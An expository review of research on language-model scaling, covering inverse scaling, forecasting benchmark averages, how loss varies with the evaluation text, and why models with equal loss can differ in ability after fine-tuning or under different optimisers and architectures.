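Wei, Kim and colleagues attribute this U-shape to the easier problem hidden in each task. A small model may be unable to solve either that problem or the real one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model solves the easier one, which gives the wrong answer, and a large enough model solves the real one.

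Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later instructions. Larger scale doesn't always help, either. McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 still wrongly correcting a spelling error in an example from Resisting Correction. Loss falls throughout these changes, so it doesn't indicate when a trend will reverse.

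We can't tell from the contest how common inverse scaling is, because entrants were searching for it. Lourie, Hu and Cho provide better evidence, because they found tasks with inverse scaling in a collection that nobody had assembled for that purpose.

### Why averages are easier to forecast

Most of the 46 tasks were unpredictable individually, but Gadre and colleagues forecast their average closely because errors in the separate forecasts partly cancel. If each forecast were typically off by 10 percentage points and the errors were independent, the forecast of the average would typically be off by only about 1.5 points.

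Errors that all the forecasts share don't cancel out. If the predicted loss is too low, for example, the accuracy forecasts will be too high on nearly every task where accuracy rises as loss falls.

Gadre and colleagues tested how many tasks they needed to include in the average to predict it well. They kept only tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model beat chance by some margin, then gradually raised the margin. Their forecasts stayed fairly accurate after they dropped 40 of the 46 tasks, but became much worse when they dropped more.

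An average can also be easy to forecast because some of its tasks hardly change. Suppose 29 of 46 tasks stay at chance, as predicted, and the forecasts for the other 17 are all 5 points too high. The forecast for the average is then less than 2 points too high, even though the forecasts were wrong for every task on which the model improved.

Averages are still useful for choosing between training runs. When Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by predicted average error, the ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking. But averages are much less useful for predicting whether a model can do a particular task. A 2-point gain in the average over 46 tasks could come from 2 points on every task, or from 92 points on one task and none on the rest.

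### Equal loss on an unpredictable curve

*Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues on tuning small models, seems to contradict the 2025 count, although Lourie and Cho worked on both. It assumes that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal, so it compares model designs by loss alone.

The two papers are compatible because accuracy on a task can follow the same curve against loss for every model and still be hard to forecast. Suppose accuracy on some task falls from 40% to 30% as loss drops from 3.5 to 3.0, then climbs to 60% at a loss of 2.5. If all models trained on the same data follow this curve, any model with a loss of 3.0 will score about 30%, whatever its size or design. But a forecaster who has seen only losses above 3.0 would expect accuracy to keep falling.

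A researcher can choose between two designs without knowing the curve. If one design reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches every point on the curve with less compute, including the 60%. With the same compute, though, the better design can score lower. If it reaches a loss of 3.0 and the worse design reaches 3.5, the better design scores 10 points lower on this task.

Lourie and colleagues tested the assumption by comparing pre-norm and post-norm transformers. On several tasks that even small models can partly solve, such as ARC-Easy, both designs followed the same trend between loss and accuracy. These models had at most 134 million parameters, so the test provides little evidence about abilities that appear only in much larger ones. On noisy tasks, equal loss implies only a similar spread of scores, so two models with the same loss can still score differently.

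Lourie and colleagues stress that the assumption holds only while the training data stays the same. A developer can therefore use loss to compare two architectures, but not two training sets. The 2025 paper found the same limit with C4 and RedPajama.

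## How much depends on the text on which loss is measured?

A model's loss varies from text to text, and the choice of text can change which of two models looks better. Developers usually measure loss on held-out text of the same kind as the training data. This is a fair way to compare models trained on the same corpus, but not models trained on different corpora, because each is then tested on different text.

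*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports losses for three models that differ only in their training text. They share an architecture and tokenizer, and each has 417 million parameters and was trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web pages, and The Pile mixes web pages with papers, books, code and other sources. The last column shows the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

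| Training text | Loss on the same kind of text | Average loss on five corpora | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Of the three models, the one trained on The Pile has the lowest loss on text like its training data, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts the benchmark answers much better. Averaging loss over several corpora doesn't solve the problem, because the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models tie on that average but are 0.74 nats apart on the answers. The ranking also depends on the benchmark, since the C4 model has the lowest loss of the three on HellaSwag answers and the highest on MMLU answers.

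We can't compare losses across texts, partly because some texts are easier to predict. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, fitted a separate scaling law to each of six corpora, using the same tokenizer for all of them. Their estimates of the irreducible loss ranged from 0.85 nats for StarCoder, a corpus of computer code, to 2.17 for FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. If these estimates are right, a loss of 1.5 would be mediocre on StarCoder, but no model could reach it on FineWeb.

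### Predicting one loss from another

Losses on different texts are still closely related. Suppose that on each of two corpora, the part of the loss above the irreducible loss falls as a power of compute:

$$L_0 - E_0 = a\,C^{-p}, \qquad L_1 - E_1 = b\,C^{-q}$$

Solving the first equation for $C$ and substituting it into the second gives a formula that links the two losses directly:

$$L_1 = K\,(L_0 - E_0)^{\kappa} + E_1, \qquad \kappa = \frac{q}{p}, \quad K = b\,a^{-\kappa}$$

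Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this formula on pairs of models, one trained on each corpus. The two models in a pair had the same architecture, training recipe, and number of parameters and training tokens. There were 88 models for each corpus, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The formula fitted well and extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute of the largest runs used in the fit. The exponent $\kappa$ was between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair of corpora, so the relation was close to a straight line.

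A second version of the formula links a model's loss on its training corpus to its loss on some other text. Here $E_1$ is the loss that an unlimited model trained on the first corpus would still have on the other text. The table applies the published constants for FineWeb-Edu. The last row is about the loss that the fitted scaling law gives for the 3.3-billion-parameter model.

| Loss of a model trained on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on code of an equal-sized model trained on code | Same FineWeb-Edu model, HellaSwag answers | Same FineWeb-Edu model, ARC-Easy answers |
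|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 1.48 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 1.14 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

On HellaSwag, the loss on the answers falls almost in step with the training loss. On ARC-Easy it falls faster and faster, by about 0.2 nats for each 0.1-nat drop in training loss between the first two rows and about 0.3 between the last two. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that questions like ARC-Easy's resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn to predict. When they took models trained on mostly English text and tested them on code, they found the opposite pattern, with further gains in predicting English bringing smaller and smaller gains on code.

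The formula is most useful to a developer who has already trained a large model on one corpus and is considering another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated this situation by training only eight small models on the new corpus. They then used the loss of the large FineWeb-Edu model to estimate how well a large model trained on the new corpus would predict benchmark answers. The table shows the average error over five new corpora, next to the errors of two simpler methods.

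| Benchmark | Using the FineWeb-Edu model's loss | Extrapolating from compute on the new corpus alone | Assuming the corpus makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and technology | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

The formula beat plain extrapolation on three of the four, but only slightly. A 10% error is also larger than it looks, because at a loss of 3 nats it changes each token's probability by a factor of about 1.35. The advantage was much clearer for the loss on the new corpus itself. A scaling law translated from another corpus using eight new runs explained about 99% of the variation among all 88 models, while a law fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45% and 97.5%, depending on the corpus.

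If the formula holds for every combination of model size and data, the best split of compute between parameters and tokens must be the same for both corpora, because switching corpus multiplies the exponents for parameters and data by the same $\kappa$ and their ratio doesn't change. The best split was roughly the same across the six corpora in this study. But it varied widely between Ardalani and colleagues' versions of a web corpus, so the formula probably fails for some pairs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open how general the formula is. They expect it to break down at larger scales mainly because it relies on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate accurately.

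### What shifts the relation between losses

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training recipe. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked which choices move a model off the curve that links its loss on general text to its loss on benchmark answers. They used over 6,000 checkpoints from their own models and public ones with up to 20 billion parameters. They compared models that differed in only one respect and measured the gap between the fitted curves.

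Changing the training text moved the curve by an average of 0.11 bits per byte over the range compared, while changing the tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length or optimiser settings moved it by 0.01 or less. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

The result for architecture is the most surprising. Mamba models stayed close to the curve of transformers trained on the same text, even though Mamba processes text by updating a fixed-size memory instead of using earlier tokens directly, as a transformer does.

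Two models with the same loss on a corpus can differ more on a single benchmark than on an average of several. A Mamba model and a transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that corpus, but their losses on ARC-Easy answers were 5.27 and 5.73. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gap shrank to 0.16 nats. For the pairs trained on The Pile and C4, the average gap was 0.03 nats or less.

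One group of public models also lay clearly off the curve, although their training text and architecture matched. These models use the same table of numbers to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is the cause but did not test it. The researchers' own models had at most 420 million parameters, and they tried only common optimiser settings, so an unusual training method might still shift the curve.

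Lourie and colleagues call this result the perplexity-capability correspondence, and their comparison of model designs relies on it. The name slightly overstates the evidence, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers, and accuracy also depends on the loss on the wrong ones. One of their Mamba models followed the predicted curve on ARC-Challenge but never scored above chance.

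### Hundreds of losses for one model

Five corpora are still a coarse sample of what people write. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures perplexity on 546 domains of English text and code, including 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages and many academic fields. The researchers trained six one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training corpus, each on about 150 billion tokens. They removed training documents that overlapped with the test text, except for code.

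Some of the losses rose as training continued. Between 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains, and the one trained on mC4-en, another filtered web corpus, got worse on 43. The other four models had only six such cases in total. For example, the mC4-en model got worse at predicting discussions of dating and sexuality, perhaps because the filters that cleaned its training data had removed pages containing terms common in those discussions.

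An average can hide declines like these. If a model's loss falls by 0.1 nats on 500 domains and rises by 0.2 on another 50, its average loss over all 550 still falls by about 0.07 nats. Rates of improvement also differ between domains. For the four more stable models, the loss typically fell almost twice as fast on the most improved domain as on the least improved one.

The C4 model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one source and 14 on academic papers from another. Guessing evenly among the tokens in its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of only about 50,000. The first source includes the papers' formatting code, and C4's filters remove most text that looks like code. A high loss on a domain can therefore come from how the text was prepared, and Magnusson and colleagues warn against treating perplexity on scientific papers as a measure of scientific knowledge.

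They also compared perplexity on each source with the six models' benchmark scores. For HellaSwag, the rank correlation was −0.77 with perplexity on C4 and 0.94 with perplexity on RedPajama, so lower perplexity went with better scores when measured on C4 but with worse scores when measured on RedPajama. No source's perplexity correlated well with scores on all eight benchmarks. The individual correlations are unreliable, though, because there were only six models and their order on a benchmark changed a lot from one checkpoint to the next.

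### Choosing training data by its correlation with a benchmark

If loss on some texts tracks a benchmark better than loss on others, a developer could train on the texts whose loss tracks it best. Magnusson and colleagues cautioned against simply doing this, because a correlation may reflect a superficial overlap between the training and test text. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, selected texts this way and then trained new models to test whether the method worked.

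They took 90 public models and measured each one's bits per byte on text from tens of thousands of websites. For a given benchmark, they then gave every website $j$ a score:

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k<l} \operatorname{sign}(y_k - y_l)\,\big(\operatorname{rank}_j(x_k) - \operatorname{rank}_j(x_l)\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is the error of model $k$ on the benchmark, and $x_k$ is its loss on the website. The sum runs over all pairs of models. A pair raises the score if the model with more errors also has the higher loss on that website, and lowers it if that model has the lower loss.

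Suppose three models have error rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. On one website, their losses are in the same order, with ranks 3, 2 and 1, and the score is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$. On another, the first two models swap places, with ranks 2, 3 and 1, and the score is $-1 + 1 + 2 = 2$, so the first website is the better choice. Using ranks keeps a few extreme losses, like those in *Paloma*, from dominating the result.

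Thrush and colleagues took all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next highest, and so on until they had enough. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise similar pages elsewhere. The method doesn't require training new language models or knowing what the public models were trained on.

Its justification assumes that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of the losses on different websites, and that no weight is negative. A developer can then sample training text in proportion to the weights, which makes the training loss equal to that weighted sum. Lowering the training loss therefore also lowers the expected benchmark error.

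In tests with 160-million-parameter models, the selected data beat a popular method based on word overlap on all eight benchmarks. It also matched the hand-designed filter that had done best in an earlier comparison. Thrush and colleagues then announced a further experiment before running it, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and an average of 22 benchmarks. Their method beat the hand-designed filter when both started from lightly processed web text, and its advantage grew with scale. The two were about equal when they started from text that was already heavily filtered.

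### When loss on the task's own text misleads

The failures so far came from measuring loss on the wrong text. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found cases in which even lower loss on the task's own data accompanied worse performance. They pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on web text in one or two languages. They took checkpoints at various points in pretraining, trained each one further on example translations, and measured its loss on held-out translations and the quality of the translations it produced.

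To describe how well the pretraining text suited a language pair, they used a score based on the shares of that text in the source language ($P_s$) and the target language ($P_t$):

$$A = P_s P_t + 0.7\,P_s + 0.8\,P_t$$

The table shows what happened to English-to-French translation.

| Pretraining text | Suitability score | Loss on translations with more pretraining | Translation quality (BLEU) with more pretraining |
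|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half French | 1 | Fell | Rose |
| French only | 0.8 | Fell | Rose |
| English only | 0.7 | Fell | Rose, then became erratic or fell |
| German only | 0 | Fell | Rose, then became erratic or fell |
| Romanian only | 0 | Fell | Rose, then became erratic or fell |

A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that all five corpora were worth more training. BLEU can behave oddly, but the results were similar with COMET, which uses a trained model to judge translations, and with BLEU on a smaller model with 770 million parameters.

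One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model predicts each token from correct preceding text when loss is measured, but from its own output when it translates. Isik and colleagues don't settle the cause, and their suitability score doesn't predict when the mismatch occurs. For English to German, BLEU improved steadily even after pretraining on French or Romanian alone, for which the suitability score is 0. Isik and colleagues recommend tracking translation scores directly and treating an irregular curve as a sign that the pretraining text is a poor fit.

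The amount of translation data also mattered. The declines after English-only pretraining appeared when the models trained on 42 million or 210 million tokens of translations. With the full set of 21 billion tokens, pretraining made almost no difference to quality.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) reports a similar split in chemistry. The models learned to fill in hidden symbols in molecules written as strings, using the context on both sides. The researchers then tested whether the models could help predict 36 molecular properties.

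The pretraining loss and the loss on the molecules in the property tests both fell steadily with more parameters, data and compute. Larger models usually predicted properties better too. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which the gains shrank or reversed. The lower loss from longer training was the least reliable sign of better property prediction. In a run of four passes through the data, performance on the properties peaked before the end of the first pass.

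The decline was clearest when Sagawa and Kojima froze the pretrained model and fitted only a simple linear predictor to its output. On 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower loss tended to give worse predictions. When they trained the whole model on each task, performance mostly levelled off early instead. They suggest that long pretraining makes a model too specialised in filling in symbols.

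The tests of data and training length used a model with under 5 million parameters, and filling in hidden symbols differs from predicting the next token. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in large language models. However, the models kept getting better at predicting the test molecules' symbols, so the failure in chemistry did not happen because those molecules were too unfamiliar.

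## Why can models with equal loss differ in ability?

Two models with equal loss can differ in ability because loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to one particular body of text. Many different parameter settings produce almost the same probabilities on that text, but the resulting models can behave differently on other text or after further training. Most of the clear cases appear after fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a base model on examples of a task. Base models with equal loss usually differ little in ability when tested without fine-tuning, with one recent exception.

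### Flat and sharp solutions

On real text, nobody knows how close a model is to the lowest possible loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, therefore generated artificial text from known rules. One dataset came from a random grammar, for which the lowest possible loss is 3.196 nats. They trained transformers to fill in hidden words in these sentences from the words on both sides. Then they froze each model and tested whether a simple classifier trained on its internal state could identify the grammatical category of part of a sentence.

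| Model | Loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make the tasks harder | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same architecture and 235 million parameters. The third is a hypothetical model whose internal state is just the list of correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss and the worst accuracy, because predicting the hidden word perfectly doesn't necessarily make the sentence's structure easy to extract from the model's internal state.

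Deliberate sabotage shows only that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but ordinary choices about training length and model size also produced differences. When Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had stopped falling, accuracy continued to rise. Larger models also beat smaller ones with the same loss, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the dataset.

Accuracy tracked the flatness of the solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Liu and colleagues measured this by the trace of the Hessian, $\text{Tr}(H)$, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all parameters. Near a minimum, adding independent random noise with variance $s^2$ to every parameter raises the loss, on average, by about

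$$\frac{s^2}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

On a third task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Given these traces, the same noise would do about 2.4 times as much damage to the sabotaged model.

Ordinary training tends towards flat solutions even though it isn't designed to. Each step uses a small random batch of text, and because no model can predict every word, individual batches still change the parameters when the average loss can't fall any further. Liu and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, these changes slowly move the parameters to flatter solutions with the same loss.

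It is less clear why flatness should help with other tasks. "Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream" proves a connection only for a toy language of balanced brackets, in which a small network has to fill in one hidden bracket. The network can count left and right brackets, which takes two neurons, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions have a perfect loss, but the flattest one counts, and counting also works on strings that don't balance.

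Developers of large models are far from reaching the lowest possible loss on real text, because doing so would take too much computation. The experiments show how models with equal loss can differ in ability, but we can learn little about real language models from the size of those differences.

### Longer training can make a model harder to fine-tune

Flatness matters in practice because fine-tuning changes the parameters too. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving on every benchmark they tried until pretraining ended at 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the final checkpoint did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on AlpacaEval (a test of following instructions) and about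 2% on ARC. It performed about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

These checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Then they added random noise of a fixed size to the trained parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. With more pretraining, perplexity after the noise fell at first, because the gains from training outweighed this damage, then rose as the damage grew faster than the gains. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

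Springer and colleagues explain this with a much simpler network that just multiplies its input by two $d \times d$ matrices. Such a network learns the features of its training task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the loss, but it also gives noise something new to disrupt. With noise of variance $\gamma^2$, the loss after the noise changes by about

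$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

Suppose that $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 from the loss and adds 1 to the damage, so the network benefits from learning it. A feature of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.10, so a network that will be exposed to this noise would do better without it. The network learns weak features last, so training for longer eventually makes it perform worse under the noise.

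A developer can limit the damage by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, but then the model may learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues also chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, and enough pretraining still made the small models worse at two of the six tasks. When the models were fine-tuned on four of the six, including mathematics and code, their perplexity on general web text also eventually rose with more pretraining, which suggests that fine-tuning had erased some of what they knew.

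It's unclear how far this applies to larger models. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter in total. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

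Liu and colleagues had found that extra training helps, which sounds like the opposite result. Springer and colleagues point out that pretraining on web text rarely converges, so the two don't contradict each other. Liu's models had nothing left to learn, and extra training could only move them to flatter places, whereas OLMo-1B was still learning. If fragile parameters are the problem, one remedy is to steer pretraining towards flat solutions from the start, which is the idea behind *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). (Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during later training.)

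Models with equal loss could also differ in how easily fine-tuning damages them. A small model trained for a long time can match the loss of a larger one trained for less time. If Springer and colleagues are right, the small model may still lose more of its knowledge in fine-tuning, though they didn't compare such models.

### Weight decay that raises the loss but helps fine-tuning

Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step. Many developers set its strength to 0.1, and those who tune it usually pick the value that gives the lowest validation loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, checked whether that value is also best for a model that will be fine-tuned. They pretrained five groups of models, varying only weight decay within each group. Then they fine-tuned the models on six sets of worked solutions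 in subjects from mathematics to medicine, and tested them on new questions.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best weight decay for loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two values agree only for the 4-billion-parameter model. Han and colleagues tried just three settings for that model (0, 0.1 and 1.0), so a finer search might have found that the values differ.

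The over-trained group in the last row is the most striking. The table below gives its losses, its average accuracy on five common-sense and science benchmarks before fine-tuning, and its ranking on the reasoning questions afterwards.

| Weight decay | Validation loss | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% | 3rd |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% | 1st |
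| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% | 2nd |

Before fine-tuning, the model with the lowest loss also had the highest accuracy. After fine-tuning, it performed worst of the three. The difference in tasks between the two tests doesn't seem to be the reason, because weight decay above 0.1 also helped when Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on the common-sense benchmarks themselves. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because the models in the first and last rows differ in loss by almost 0.1 nats, about five times the variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between random seeds.

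Han and colleagues looked for reasons inside the models. With higher weight decay, a simple classifier could identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately from the model's internal state, much as in Liu's experiments. The matrices that control attention also became simpler, and the gap between training and validation loss narrowed, which suggests less memorisation. Any of these changes might help a model adapt, but Han and colleagues acknowledge having shown only correlations. The effect of weight decay on fine-tuned performance is better established, since nothing else varied within a group.

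Models that learned new tasks better sometimes also forgot more of what they knew. Han and colleagues think that in very large or heavily over-trained models, a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than being easy to fine-tune.

### An optimiser that raises scores at nearly equal loss

In the cases so far, the differences show up once someone changes the model or probes its internal state. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between base models without any fine-tuning. The paper starts from the fact that pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, mathematics and code. Each source has its own ideal parameters, so training has to find a compromise.

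Suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on two sources of text. Its loss on each source is the squared distance between the parameter and that source's ideal value, plus a constant. Consider two regions of parameter values, with positions measured from the middle of each. In the first, the ideal values are −1 and 1 and the constant is 1. In the second, they are −0.1 and 0.1 and the constant is 1.99. In both regions, the best compromise is 0, where the loss on each source is 2. A new task has an ideal value twice as far out, at 2 in the first region and 0.2 in the second. At the compromise, the loss on this task is 5 in the first region but only 2.03 in the second. Two models with equal training loss can therefore differ a lot on a new task, and the better one is in the region where the sources' ideal values are close together.

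Finding the ideal parameters for every source would take far too much computation, so Chen and colleagues use the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. If two sources have similar gradients, a step that helps with one also helps with the other. A training program normally computes the gradients for several batches of text at the same parameters and adds them up. Nexus instead takes a small step on a copy of the model after each batch, so each later gradient is computed at parameters that earlier batches have shifted. It then uses the copy's total movement as the gradient for the real update. On average, this also pushes the model towards parameters where the gradients agree, with almost no extra computation. Larger steps on the copy make the push stronger.

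The table compares models with 3 billion parameters. AdamW is the standard optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates), and Nexus is an add-on to it.

| Method | Step size on the copy | Validation loss | Similarity of gradients | Average accuracy, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | – | 1.606 | 0.45 | 37.1% |
| With Nexus | 0.01 | 1.598 | 0.45 | 38.2% |
| With Nexus | 0.04 | 1.600 | 0.54 | 39.5% |
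| With Nexus | 0.10 | 1.602 | 0.55 | 40.2% |
| With Nexus | 0.40 | 1.622 | 0.57 | 37.7% |

From the second row to the fourth, accuracy rises by two points while the loss gets slightly worse. Muon, a newer optimiser, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats compared with AdamW and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, the 0.004-nat reduction from Nexus with a step size of 0.10 would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points, a tenth of the gain Nexus achieved.

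Scores on single benchmarks vary much more than the average. More than half of the gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 44% to 59%. With a different learning-rate schedule, GSM8K fell from 60% to 59%, while MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, rose from 32% to 41%. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Nexus scored 29.6% and AdamW scored 32.8%, but AdamW's score dropped to 23.4% with twice as much training, so a three-point gap means little. Loss on the benchmark answers is better evidence because its average over all eight benchmarks fell by about 0.03 nats under both schedules.

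The evidence for the proposed cause is also mixed. GSM8K gained the most in the main comparison, and its ideal parameters ended up closer to the trained model, but its gradients became less similar to those of the pretraining text. The extra steps do seem to matter, though, because rescaling the gradients without them brought no benefit, and Muon's gains were no larger than its lower loss would predict.

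Nexus may work partly by changing which text has the most influence. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training text from 10% to 70%, the gain from Nexus on mathematics shrank, and its gain on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points. They suggest that Nexus acts like an automatic change to the data mix that gives more weight to sources that are scarce or hard to learn.

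### Deep, wide and sparse models

Architecture might also affect what a model learns on the way to a given loss. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, compared two pre-norm transformers with 3 billion parameters, both trained on 250 billion tokens. One was deep and narrow, with 512 layers. The other had 128 layers, each twice as wide. (They count the two halves of a transformer block as separate layers.)

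The wide model had the lower training loss, but the two models' average scores on 14 benchmarks were almost identical, at 52.2% for the wide model and 52.3% for the deep one. The wide model did better on eight, including HellaSwag and LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The deep model did better on the other six, including MMLU (52.9% against 51.5%) and GSM8K (38.1% against 35.3%). Chen and Wei suggest that depth helps with complex reasoning.

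Their other results cast doubt on this interpretation. They trained the deep model at twice the wide model's peak learning rate. In a separate comparison, they trained the deep model at the lower rate, and its average fell to 49.4% and its GSM8K score to 31.1%, both below the wide model's. The apparent advantage of depth in reasoning could therefore come from the higher learning rate, or from depth allowing that higher rate.

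Chen and Wei's second example is a fairer comparison, because both models had 512 layers and the same learning rate. A modified post-norm transformer averaged 50.5%, while a pre-norm one with slightly lower training loss averaged 49.5%. But a one-point difference between single runs isn't enough to overturn Lourie and colleagues' finding that the two designs score alike at equal loss in much smaller models.

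Unlike ordinary transformers, mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They can therefore store a lot of information without much computation per token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. A mixture-of-experts model with the same loss as an ordinary model may therefore be better at recalling facts but worse at reasoning.

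### Why earlier comparisons found so little effect

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that, for models trained on the same text, architecture and optimiser settings barely change the relation between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. They didn't fine-tune their models, which explains part of the conflict. Han's over-trained models also ranked in order of loss until they were fine-tuned. Two base models can lie on the same curve relating the two losses and still respond differently to further training.

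This doesn't explain why Nexus raised the scores of base models, but the disagreement there is mostly about what counts as a small effect. Nexus lowered the loss on benchmark answers by about 0.03 nats per token, or roughly 0.01 bits per byte if a token is about four bytes long. That is about as large as the biggest shifts Mayilvahanan and colleagues found from changing the architecture or optimiser settings. On their charts, a Nexus model would lie almost on the same curve as an AdamW model, even though its average accuracy was three points higher.

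Small differences between models can also make loss and ability seem unrelated when they aren't. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained a Mamba model with 130 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with Muon for some of the parameters. Muon lowered the loss by 0.017 nats, but average accuracy on seven tasks was almost the same, at 42.0% against 41.7%. They concluded that lower loss doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy in models this small.

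But a gain of 0.3 points is about what one would expect from a fall in loss of 0.017 nats. Gadre and colleagues' formula for models trained on RedPajama predicts roughly that much at this level of loss, though the texts and tasks were different. The test was also too noisy to settle the question. The difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, and each optimiser was run only once.

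The measured difference in ability also depends on the choice of tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used benchmarks such as HellaSwag and MMLU, whereas the largest gain from Nexus was on GSM8K, where a model must write out several steps of reasoning. Chen and Wei's deep and wide models differed by 0.1 points on average but by 3.6 on C-Eval, and a mixture-of-experts model's gains on factual questions could offset its losses on reasoning.

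## What does an average over all tokens hide?

The loss is an average, so two models can have the same loss for different reasons. One might be slightly unsure about every token, while the other is almost certain about most tokens and badly wrong about a few. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests that such models may have different abilities, and uses the losses on individual tokens in its forecasts. The less accurate of two models can have the lower average loss, and the average hardly changes when a model fails only on rare tokens, however serious the failure is.

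### When the less accurate model has the lower loss

Suppose two models answer two-option questions. Model A always gives the right option a probability of 0.55. Model B gives it 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.10 on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each question, in nats | 0.598 | 0.051 on 80%, 2.303 on 20% |
| Average loss | 0.598 | 0.502 |
| Perplexity | 1.82 | 1.65 |
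| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |

Model B has the lower loss, although model A gets every question right. Accuracy depends only on whether the right option's probability is above 0.5, while loss depends on the probability itself. Model A's probabilities for the right options are far too low, since a model that is always right should give them probabilities close to 1.

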